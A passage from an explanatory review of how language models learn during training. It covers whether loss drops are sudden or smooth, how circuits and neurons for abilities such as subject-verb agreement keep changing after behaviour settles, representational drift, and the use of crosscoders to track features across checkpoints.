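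*Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022), a review of research on animal learning, traces warnings about averaged learning curves back to the 1930s. Individual animals often go from novice to expert quickly, but at different times, so the group average rises slowly. Moore and Kuchibhotla recommend aligning the animals' curves at the point where each one reaches a set level of performance, which makes the sudden improvement visible in the average too. Aligning the curves this way can also exaggerate the improvement, because a noisy score is likely to be unusually high when it first reaches that level.

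*One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how humans and animals learn categories, recounts the psychologist William Estes's warning that a mean curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. The loss curve in the example would be the same if every token's loss fell gradually as 5*a*^(−0.5). The averaging argument therefore shows only that a smooth loss curve is compatible with sudden learning. To show that sudden learning happens, researchers need a theory that predicts it or measurements of individual predictions.

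### Learning one pattern at a time

An early theory came from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. A two-layer linear network can compute only what a one-layer linear network can, but it learns differently.

The theory splits the relationship between inputs and correct outputs into independent patterns, called modes. Each mode has a strength *s*, which measures how strongly its inputs and outputs are correlated in the training data. The network represents a mode through a weight *a* in the first layer and a weight *b* in the second, and learns it as the product *u* = *ab* grows towards *s*. This is the product example from the discussion of phase transitions, with *s* in place of the target 1. If *a* and *b* start out small and equal, and the inputs are uncorrelated, then

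*T* d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*),

where *T* is a constant set by the learning rate. Growth is fastest when *u* is half of *s*. A mode of strength 1 that starts at one millionth reaches 10% of its final strength at time 5.8*T* and 90% at 8.0*T*. The learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the strength, so a mode half as strong takes nearly twice as long.

The loss falls in distinct steps when a few modes have very different strengths, but when many modes have similar strengths, the drops overlap and form a smooth curve. With the numbers above, neighbouring drops overlap if each mode is at least about three-quarters as strong as the one before it.

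*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies the theory to learning about living things. In one example, the network learns which properties belong to a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It learns to distinguish animals from plants before it learns to distinguish birds from fish, because the first distinction explains more of the data and so is a stronger mode. In a single-layer network, every mode is instead learned fastest at the start and approaches its final strength as 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), with the same timescale *T*. The plateaus and sudden rises therefore come from having more than one layer.

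In this model, a step in the output corresponds to a step in the internal features. The hidden layer represents each mode with a strength of √*u*, apart from an arbitrary rotation. For the mode of strength 1, the feature grows from 10% to 90% of its final size between 4.6*T* and 7.6*T*, so it starts to rise earlier than the output and takes somewhat longer.

It is less clear whether this carries over to ordinary networks. In their 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues also simulated a network with nonlinear neurons on the same task and got similar curves, but they expected the resemblance to depend on the task.

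### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used the same idea to explain why the loss follows a power law. They supposed that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible skills and facts, which they called quanta. Their model makes three assumptions:

- A network has either learned a quantum or not.
- Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
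- The frequencies with which predictions need the quanta follow a power law, so that the *k*th most common quantum is needed for a share of examples proportional to *k*^−(α+1).

After a network has learned *n* quanta, its remaining avoidable loss comes from the examples that need a quantum it hasn't learned. Adding up *k*^−(α+1) for every *k* above *n* gives approximately *n*^−α/α, so the avoidable loss falls as a power of *n*. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the size of the network, and the avoidable loss is a power law in size with exponent α. If rarer quanta take proportionally more steps to learn, the avoidable loss is also a power law in training steps, with exponent α/(α+1). The earlier example, with an exponent of 0.5, corresponds to α = 1.

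The same sum gives the size of each jump. Learning the *n*th quantum removes about α/*n* of the remaining avoidable loss. With α = 0.4, the fifth quantum removes about 8% and the five-hundredth removes 0.08%. Under this model, jumps should be easy to see early in training and practically invisible later.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that satisfies the assumptions. Each input contained 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and some subtasks came up much more often than others. In small networks, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the average over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law.

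The evidence from language models was mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. This could still fit the hypothesis if most tokens depend on several quanta, but that makes the hypothesis harder to test. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also noted that the sharp drops they found could be noise, and that several training runs at each size would help to check this.

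They also looked for quanta directly by grouping 10,000 tokens by how similar their gradients were, assuming that tokens that rely on the same skill push the weights in similar directions. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory, but also with a range of other theories.

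### Following individual tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested the averaging explanation on much larger models. They recorded the loss on each token in a fixed test set and fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to it:

ℓ(*a*) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ[1 − σ(λ(*a* − τ))], where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *a* is the position along the axis, which can be training steps, amount of data or model size. The learning time τ is the middle of the drop, Δ is its height, and λ is its sharpness. The drop goes from 10% to 90% complete over a distance of 4.4/λ.

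The rate at which a token's loss falls is a bump centred on τ, which Wang and colleagues call a learning pulse. If all pulses have roughly the same shape *g*, the rate at which the average loss falls is

−d*L*/d*a* ≈ ∫ *p*(τ) *g*(*a* − τ) dτ,

where *p*(τ) is the learning-time spectrum, the share of tokens learned at each point on the axis. This operation is a convolution. It places a copy of the pulse at every learning time, weights each copy by the share of tokens learned then, and adds them up. In the worked example the pulses are infinitely narrow, so the slope of the loss is just the spectrum multiplied by 5. Wider pulses blur the spectrum slightly.

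Wang and colleagues checked the formula in more than 110 training runs. For training steps, they used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. For data, they trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times, on 1 to 35 billion tokens. For size, they trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. In all three cases, the spectrum was close to a power law, and combining it with a single shared pulse closely reproduced the slope of the loss. In further tests on a 19-million-parameter model with different data and ways of splitting text into tokens, the reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the slope.

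Wang and colleagues ran a stronger test with artificial arithmetic problems, where they could choose how many problems of each difficulty to include. When all ten difficulty levels were equally common, the network still learned the easy problems first, but the average loss fell in a nearly straight line instead of following a power law. This supports the claim that the shape of the loss curve depends on when the network learns each item.

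The language models learned in a mostly unsurprising order. They learned common tokens before rare ones, general prose before code, and tokens predictable from a few preceding words before those that need a long context.

Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to speed up training. They trained a 290-million-parameter model, estimated the learning times of a billion candidate tokens, and ranked pieces of text by the share of their tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the high-ranking text and less of the low-ranking. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. In the arithmetic task, where they could examine why changing the mixture helps, the individual drops came earlier but were no steeper.

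The speed-up shows that learning times are useful, but it does not depend on learning being stepwise. Text whose loss is about to fall a lot is worth training on whether the fall is sudden or gradual. A second version of the method predicted the loss on each piece of text with a power law instead of a set of steps, and made training about 1.12 times as fast.

The fits leave some doubt about how abrupt the drops are. A sigmoid can be wide, and fitting one to each token picks out a single main drop even if the loss fell in several stages, as Michaud and colleagues found for most tokens across model sizes. Wang and colleagues report that the average pulses for different kinds of text have almost the same shape, with a similarity of at least 0.999 out of 1. But fitted sigmoids all give the same kind of symmetrical bump, so some of that similarity is automatic to the extent that the pulses come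 from the fits. The better evidence for real steps is that, in the examples they show, the same token's loss dropped at a similar time in three runs with different random seeds, which noise would not cause.

### From a token's loss to a feature

Even a perfectly sharp drop in one token's loss does not show that any feature changed abruptly, because a feature can grow steadily and affect the output only after it crosses a threshold.

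For example, suppose a feature's strength *f* rises at a constant rate from 0 to 10 over a training run. A neuron activates only when *f* exceeds 4, and then adds 5(*f* − 4) to the logit of the correct token. Before the neuron activates, the only other candidate token has a logit 5 higher than the correct token's. Once the neuron is active, the loss on the correct token is log(1 + e^(5 − 5(*f* − 4))). The loss stays at 5.0 for the first 40% of the run and is below 0.1 by the 55% mark. Fitting a sigmoid to the loss would identify a short learning event in the middle of the run, even though the feature grew at a constant rate throughout.

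One could also make the opposite mistake and miss a change in the activations, since every token's loss would stay flat in the earlier rotation example. Token-level loss curves are much more informative than the average, but they can't replace measuring the activations.

### Splitting the loss by direction in weight space

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, came closer to studying the internals by tracing changes in loss to particular movements of the weights. One token may depend on several skills learned at different times, in which case even that token's loss curve is a sum of steps. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), addresses this problem.

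If the weights move from θ_t to θ_(t+1) between two checkpoints, POLCA attributes to each direction *b* the following share of the change in the loss on example *x*:

⟨*b*, ∇*L*(*x*; θ_t)⟩ ⟨*b*, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩ + ½*c* ⟨*b*, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩².

The angle brackets stand for dot products. The first term is the slope of the example's loss along *b* multiplied by the distance the weights moved along *b*. The second corrects for the curvature *c* of the loss in that direction. The method estimates *c* because calculating it exactly for every example would take too much computation. If the slope is −2, the weights move by 0.1 and the curvature is 4, the direction accounts for a change of −0.2 + 0.02 = −0.18. Adding up these changes over the run gives one curve for each pair of example and direction.

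Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions using checkpoints taken at regular intervals. At each checkpoint, they found the direction in which the training loss curved most sharply, excluding directions they already had. They discarded any direction along which the average loss rose overall. For each remaining direction, they grouped examples whose loss curves along it had similar shapes.

They first tried this on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. To produce each digit of the answer, the model has to add the digits in that column and sometimes a 1 carried from the previous column. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them fairly well by position, because the model learned different positions at different times. But it didn't isolate the digits that needed a carry, which made up only 51% of the group with the most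 carries. With POLCA, they made up 97% of the best group, which contained 74% of the relevant digits that needed a carry.

POLCA had an advantage in this comparison because it produces groups for each of up to 50 directions, and the figure is for the best group. Randomly chosen directions also gave a group with 90% carries, so the success at finding carrying seems to come more from splitting up the loss than from the particular directions used.

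The directions mattered more for timing. Kangaslahti and colleagues counted a group as having a hidden breakthrough if its curves bent most sharply after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened out. This was true of 35.5% of the groups from POLCA, 3.1% of those from random directions and none of those from ordinary loss curves. However, even a gradual curve has a point where it bends most, so the count shows late learning along these directions but doesn't measure how abrupt it was.

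They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that a simple grammatical pattern could describe. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. Some of the curves changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens was smooth.

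For a typical direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues left more than half of the 12,600 tokens out of these groups because the loss on those tokens rose along that direction. The labels also relied partly on the researchers' reading of ten typical examples. They acknowledge that a single direction may mix several concepts, and that larger models would need ways to choose directions that take less compute, and probably fewer checkpoints. POLCA finds which movements of the weights lowered the loss, but it doesn't measure what the activations represent before and after.

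### When the drop is visible

An earlier experiment did measure a model's internals, in a case where the abrupt changes were visible in the loss curve. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes training BERT, a model that fills in masked words, from three random seeds. In every run the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, which is 3.3% of the 300,000 steps they analysed.

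Chen and colleagues also tracked whether attention heads connected grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. For each type of relation, they found the head that best picked out the related word and scored how often it was right. This score jumped at the start of the drop in the loss and then levelled off. Then, while the loss was still falling, the model began to improve on a test of whether it preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced both scores with measures that give partial credit, and when they plotted them against the distance the weights had travelled instead of the number of training steps.

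To test whether the attention pattern mattered, they trained other models with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, these models chose the right sentence 67% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary BERT, and had a loss of 2.02 instead of 1.77. However, across 25 separately trained BERT models, the pattern's strength did not correlate with either the loss or the grammar score.

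The penalised models' loss curve also turned downwards earlier, at around step 6,000, and then declined much more gradually. To investigate this, Chen and colleagues had the models fill in a word from snippets of different lengths. Ordinary BERT improved suddenly at all lengths at about the same time. The penalised models also improved suddenly at each length, but at different times, starting with the longest snippets. This is the averaging argument in a real model, where similar steps produce a visible drop when they coincide and a smooth decline when they are spread out. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because Chen and colleagues had fewer checkpoints around the time ordinary BERT improved, so steps in quick succession would have appeared simultaneous.

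Chen and colleagues also caution that sudden drops like this one may result mainly from poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers fix before training. They write that the drops might disappear with the right architecture and optimiser. Their three runs used different random seeds but the same settings, so they don't test this possibility.

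## Does the mechanism keep changing after a behaviour has settled?

In BERT, attention to grammatical structure formed while the model was still improving. Other researchers have followed abilities long after the model's score levels off, and they usually find that the components behind the ability keep changing. The changes look small when they compare the steps of the computation and larger when they compare attention heads. One study of neurons found that few of the original ones remained.

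### The same steps in different heads

Early results from tracing circuits through training were reassuring. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, indirect object identification, the model reads a text that mentions John and Mary and breaks off just before naming the person John gives a drink to. The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

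In the circuit for this task, some heads detect which name occurs twice. S-inhibition heads pass this information to name-mover heads, which use it to copy the other name to the end of the sentence. Copy-suppression heads help by lowering the probability of the repeated name.

Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through the run. Another head, which continued sequences such as days of the week, lost this behaviour late in training just as a head in a different layer gained it. The model's performance hardly changed.

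To test whether the three steps stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues ablated each type of head at many checkpoints. They compared the effect on the answer with the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced the same step. Once the circuit had formed, each type's share of the effect stayed fairly constant, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the algorithm stays the same when the heads that carry it out change, so an analysis of a fully trained model may also hold for other checkpoints.

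They tested this on only one task in one family of models, and expected that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms. Their measurements also start only once every type of head is in place. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, looked at an earlier stage, when Pythia models favour the repeated name and so do worse than chance, even though their loss is falling. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head that later suppresses the repeated name did little suppression at that stage. Dahiya and Blondin copied the mature version of the head into early checkpoints of three models, which produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. The circuit in a finished model can therefore be a poor guide to how the model worked while it was learning the task.

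### Subject–verb agreement in Pythia

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced subject-verb agreement to individual neurons. They gave models pairs of openings such as "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". A model scored a point only if it preferred the right verb for both openings. They tested Pythia-1b, which has a billion parameters, and ten runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds.

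Up to step 512, every model scored below 2% because it almost always preferred the singular verb. By step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, the median score of the ten smaller models was 96.9% and Pythia-1b scored 99.0%. By the end of training, these scores had fallen slightly, to 91.7% and 94.8%.

To find the components responsible, Yao and colleagues measured the agreement gap *G*. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two verbs, the one that fits the original sentence and the one that fits its partner. They then calculated two scores for each component or group of components:

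- necessity = (*G*_original − *G*_ablated) / *G*_original
- sufficiency = (*G*_original − *G*_swapped) / (*G*_original − *G*_partner)

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the component's activation is replaced with its average. Sufficiency is the share of the difference between the two sentences' gaps that the model covers when the component receives its activation from the partner sentence. In the final Pythia-1b model, the gap was 3.48 for the original sentences and −3.48 for their partners. Replacing the activations of the circuit that Yao and colleagues eventually identified with their averages left a gap of 0.76, so the circuit's necessity was 2.72/3.48, or 78%. Using the partner sentences' activations instead gave a gap of −2.29, so its sufficiency was 5.77/6.96, or 83%.

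The table shows the lower of the two scores for the three most important heads in Pythia-1b. L15 H7 means head 7 in layer 15.

| Step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, head 7 in layer 13 had become the most important head, and it remained so. None of the ten smaller models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training, although four kept the same top head.

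The neurons changed differently. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by multiplying each one's activation by the slope of the agreement gap with respect to that activation, then counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject word they needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1b, this number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 and ended at 31. But membership was fairly stable after the early decline. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were in the set of 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were in the final set.

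Mostly the same neurons therefore stayed in use while the heads changed. Yao and colleagues checked this by blocking one head at a time and measuring how much of each neuron's effect disappeared. Early in training, the important neurons acted mainly through head L15 H7. Later they acted through both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and by the end mostly through L13 H7.

For the final Pythia-1b model, Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and the head L13 H7. Ten neurons respond to plural nouns at the subject position, L13 H7 carries the information to the end of the sentence opening, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb, though five of them push towards the wrong one. The circuit worked almost as well on sentences from Wikipedia, but its sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb came just before the verb. They chose the components partly by hand and don't consider the circuit complete,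 since L15 H2 also carries some of the information.

### Neurons that never settle

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, got a very different result for neurons. Wilam examined 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for" and the function "len", in OpenCoder-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for code. The 35 checkpoints came from between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens, a period when the learning rate was constant.

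For each construct, Wilam compared every neuron's activation when a word functioned as the construct with its activation when the same word appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. The 5% of neurons with the largest difference relative to their usual variation (7,373 neurons) counted as the construct's carriers.

Wilam generated two batches of prompts with the same underlying structures but different surrounding code. At a single checkpoint, the carriers found with the two batches overlapped by 84%. A turnover of 16% between checkpoints could therefore be noise, and Wilam subtracted this amount from the measured changes.

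Sixteen of the constructs have positions where Python's grammar fixes or narrows the next token. For example, a colon has to follow "for x in y". These positions gave 24 loss curves. The losses had mostly stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, 4% of the way through training. From then until the end, 20 curves were flat and four rose.

Over the same period, the model seemed to rely more on the current carriers. Wilam compared the rise in loss from removing them with the rise from removing a random set of the same size. The median difference was 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The increase after 84 billion tokens is uncertain because the 95% intervals at those last two points overlap widely (0.03 to 0.66 and 0.10 to 0.70). The carriers mattered more than any of 320 random sets for two constructs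 at 4 billion tokens and for eight at both later points.

The carriers never settled for any of the 169 constructs. Over intervals of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, turnover beyond noise was 40% soon after 84 billion tokens and still 30% near the end of training. Only 14% of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end. Removing the old set at the end of training raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing a random set (interval −0.01 to 0.42). The old carriers had clearly become less important than the current ones, but they may have kept some of their effect.

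Of the neurons that left a construct's set, 57% returned at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% of similar neurons outside the set. The complete set never returned. Wilam describes this as a lasting pool of neurons from which the model uses a changing sample.

Wilam predicted that the carriers would settle and fixed a rule for detecting this before looking at the data. The rule wrongly identified 12 constructs as settling at the same late checkpoint. Carrier sets overlap more when checkpoints are closer together, and near the end of training all the later checkpoints are close by. Wilam corrected the rule after finding the problem.

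To check whether the corrected rule would have detected settling if it had occurred, Wilam added artificial settling to the measured turnover curves. The rule detected more than 99% of abrupt cases at every point tested between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. It also detected more than 99% of gradual cases up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or later. So the carriers might have been settling slowly in the last three-quarters of the run, but an abrupt halt before 1.5 trillion tokens is very unlikely.

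### Why the two studies disagree about neurons

Yao and colleagues found a few dozen neurons that largely persisted, while Wilam found thousands that mostly did not, but they selected neurons by different criteria. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 and a slope of 0, meaning that changing it has no effect on the answer, and another has an activation of 0.5 and a slope of 2. The first ranks higher by strength of response, but Yao and colleagues' method multiplies activation by slope, so it gives the first a score of 0 and the second a score of 1.

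Many of Wilam's carriers may therefore respond to a construct without helping the model predict anything. If so, a small, stable group of causally important neurons could exist inside a larger population that keeps changing.

Wilam's ablation result counts against a simple version of this explanation. If the old carriers had included a stable group responsible for most of the effect, removing them at the end should have done nearly as much damage as removing the current carriers, but it did much less. A stable group could still exist outside the top 5%, or account for only part of the effect. Set size is not an obvious explanation either, because none of the constructs settled when Wilam used stricter cut-offs. However, even the smallest set under those cut-offs had 744 neurons.

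Choosing neurons by their effect on the output doesn't always produce a stable set either. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron in OLMo-7B by how much its output raised the probability of the right answer to questions about facts and words. They took the top 1% at each checkpoint and compared each set with the next. The share of neurons in either set that were in both peaked at 10.2% at step 70,000 and had fallen to 4.9% by step 600,000.

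The overlap was much higher in OLMoE, where it reached 44.2% by the end. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks and each token passes through only a few of them. The architecture may explain the difference, but the two models also differ in size, training data and length of training. Wang, Li and colleagues did not repeat the measurement at the same checkpoint to see how much the sets would change, so some of the turnover may be noise.

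Stability therefore seems to depend on the ability, the model, the number of neurons in the set and how researchers choose those neurons. Tracking the same ability in the same model with both methods would show how much the choice of method matters.

### How much of the change is sudden?

Most of the reorganisation in these studies was gradual once the behaviour had settled. In Pythia-1b, the score of L13 H7 rose between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints in the table. The largest rise, 19.5 percentage points, came between steps 8,000 and 18,000. Even if that whole rise happened in a single step, the head gained more than two-thirds of its final score of 67% at other times.

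The number of neurons fell faster, from 555 to 83 between steps 2,000 and 5,000, which is 88% of its total decline to 21. Those 3,000 steps are 2.1% of the run, so the change is abrupt on an axis of raw steps, but they take up 7.7% of a logarithmic axis starting at step 1. The count may also exaggerate the speed of the underlying change, because it depends on where the circuit crosses the 50% threshold.

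In small networks that grok, the circuit also changes quickly at first and then more slowly. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports measurements from 32 seeds on each of two tasks. After the jump in test accuracy, the circuit typically completed half of its remaining change within 350 steps, but needed 1,250 to 1,850 steps to complete 90%. If the remaining change had kept halving every 350 steps, the circuit would have completed 90% after about 1,160 steps, so it slowed somewhat more than a constant halving time would predict. The study measured each circuit's similarity to its own form at the last checkpoint, so the remaining change has to reach zero there, and the measurements can't show whether the circuit would have kept changing with more training.

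OpenCoder's carriers changed very fast at first. Around 70% of a typical construct's carriers differed between the first two checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps (0.2% of the run) apart, though noise could account for 16 percentage points of this. The pace then fell steadily. The carriers still changed continuously after the losses had levelled off, and Wilam found no abrupt end to the turnover.

The clearest abrupt changes came from two of the ten Pythia-410m runs, both of which had loss spikes (sudden, temporary rises in the loss). In one, the number of neurons needed for agreement jumped when the loss spiked at around step 83,000. None of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 were among the 30 at the end. The model's accuracy on agreement did not fall, so testing this ability alone would not have revealed the change. In the other run, the loss spiked at around step 123,000 and the model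 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree. It relearned the task with 255 neurons, only one of which was among its earlier 35.

A planned change in training can also alter a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the circuit for indirect object identification in OLMo-2-1B had a necessity of 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage, but only 9% to 13% after annealing. Annealing is a final stage in which engineers reduce the learning rate, and here they also changed the mix of training data. The model's accuracy on the task also changed considerably during training, so this behaviour was not settled in the way that agreement was in Pythia.

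### What moves the weights when the loss is flat?

As in the earlier rotation example, plain gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction that leaves the loss on every example unchanged, so something else must move the network between equivalent solutions. The main candidates are noise from the choice of training examples, regularisation (any pressure towards simpler or smaller solutions), and improvements too small to show in the measured score.

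Neuroscientists study a similar puzzle called representational drift, in which neural activity changes but behaviour does not. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analysed recordings from mice performing a learned task. The activity that represented each animal's position and movement drifted within much tighter limits than chance would predict. These limits made position and movement easier to read with a linear decoder, but part of the drift still made a fixed decoder less accurate.

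Drift is common in brains but not universal. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, review cases of stability, such as bats whose neurons keep the same spatial responses along familiar flight routes. They define drift as a change that accumulates instead of reverting. Wilam's carriers fit this definition as a set, though many individual neurons return. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that drift in recordings from two areas of the cortex did not match a steady accumulation of small random steps.

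#### Noise

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses how noise can produce drift in a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. The network trains on one example at a time, with a penalty on large weights. Its best solutions form a continuous set, and moving along the set rotates the hidden representation without changing the average loss.

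At any point in the set, the gradient along it is zero. But the penalty keeps the outputs slightly too small, so individual examples still produce gradients that push the weights slightly off the set, even though these gradients average to zero. From there, the next example's gradient usually has a small component along the set, so training pulls the weights back towards a slightly different point in it. Over many steps, the representation makes a random walk through equivalent rotations.

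For random inputs with *n* independent components, the drift rate is

*D* = η³γ⁴(*n* − 1)(*n* + 2) / [16(1 − γ)],

where η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of the penalty. The average squared angle of rotation after *t* steps is 2*Dt*, as long as the angle is small. With η and γ both 0.1 and three input components, a representation typically turns by about 10 degrees in 220,000 steps. Halving the learning rate makes *D* eight times smaller, so the typical angle is only 3.5 degrees. The formula gives no drift when *n* = 1, which agrees with the earlier example of a single rotating signal, where noise under plain gradient descent could not turn the feature.

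This theory predicts a constant rate of drift at a constant learning rate, and slower drift for inputs that are common in training. Neither prediction held in OpenCoder. Turnover kept slowing although the learning rate was constant, and the carriers of common constructs changed about as fast as those of rare ones. Wilam also measured how far the weights of one layer moved over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Early in training they moved 65% as far as they would have in a free random walk, and late in training only 30%.

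Despite these results, noise could still be the source of the movement, because the theory describes a much simpler network and a plain form of gradient descent. But the results suggest that something increasingly confines the movement. Wilam favours the explanation that noise moves the model among equivalent ways of doing the same job, within a region that shrinks as training continues. The returning neurons fit this explanation, but Wilam proposed it after seeing the results and doesn't know what makes the region shrink.

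#### Regularisation

Regularisation can give the changes a direction. Weight decay does this explicitly. Training can also favour some solutions over others with the same loss without an explicit penalty, which is known as implicit regularisation. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, trained a network on a simplified navigation task and kept training it after it had reached high performance. Its activity gradually became sparser.

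The shrinking circuits in Pythia look more like this than like a random walk, which would not consistently reduce the number of neurons across runs. Eight of the ten smaller models had no loss spikes, and in all eight the final set of neurons was much smaller than the set at step 2,000. In two of those eight, the set grew again in the second half of training. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, spread-out circuit serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one, but they did not test what causes the change.

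#### Continued learning

A model can also keep learning after its score stops improving. Pythia-1b's accuracy on agreement fell slightly after step 2,000, but its average agreement gap grew from 3.21 to 3.48, so training was still strengthening its preference for the right verb. In OpenCoder, the overall loss kept falling after the loss at the grammatical positions had levelled off, as the model learned other things with the same weights.

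New learning can cause drift even when training protects the old ability. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained a network on 18 cognitive tasks in succession while mixing in examples from earlier tasks. Its accuracy on earlier tasks almost always stayed at 95% or higher, but after 17 further tasks, the correlation between the old and new activity patterns for the same inputs had fallen to 0.59.

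In a separate image-recognition network, Si and Qin penalized changes to the first task's representation. A stronger penalty reduced drift without hurting accuracy on that task, but made the network worse at learning new ones. This links drift to new learning more directly than OpenCoder's record can. Wilam looked for signs that constructs were displacing each other's carriers, and found only a weak correlation (0.09) between a construct's turnover and the growth of the other sets.

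When a representation changes, whatever the cause, later layers have to adjust to keep the output the same. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) shows this by freezing a network's output weights after it had learned a task. When the hidden weights then drifted at random, performance deteriorated badly. Performance stayed good when all the weights continued to train, because the output weights kept adapting to the hidden ones.

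OpenCoder's training record can't separate these causes, because the amount left to learn was shrinking throughout. Turnover slowed for all 169 constructs when the learning rate finally fell in an annealing branch, but the training data changed at the same time. Wilam proposes training the same model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one.

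## When do individual features appear and disappear during pretraining?

Heads and neurons are easiest to follow when researchers already know which behaviour they support. To find features that nobody has specified in advance, researchers use dictionaries like those of sparse autoencoders. But if they train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, the features are hard to match, because the hundredth feature in one list has no connection with the hundredth in the next. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints together, so they share one list. Researchers can use crosscoders to work out when features appear and disappear during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict general text.

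### One list of features for many checkpoints

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders to compare layers and models. A crosscoder treats a feature as the same in two layers or models if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs. The rotating feature in the earlier example would therefore remain the same entry in the list.

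Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to checkpoints. Let *a*ₜ(*x*) be the activations for input *x* at checkpoint *t*. An encoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one set of feature activations:

*f*(*x*) = σ(Σₜ *E*ₜ*a*ₜ(*x*) + *b*),

where *E*ₜ and *b* are learned weights and σ sets low values to zero. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that checkpoint's activations from the shared features:

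*â*ₜ(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*)*d*ᵢₜ + *c*ₜ.

The vector *d*ᵢₜ is the direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *t*, and *c*ₜ is a constant. Training minimises

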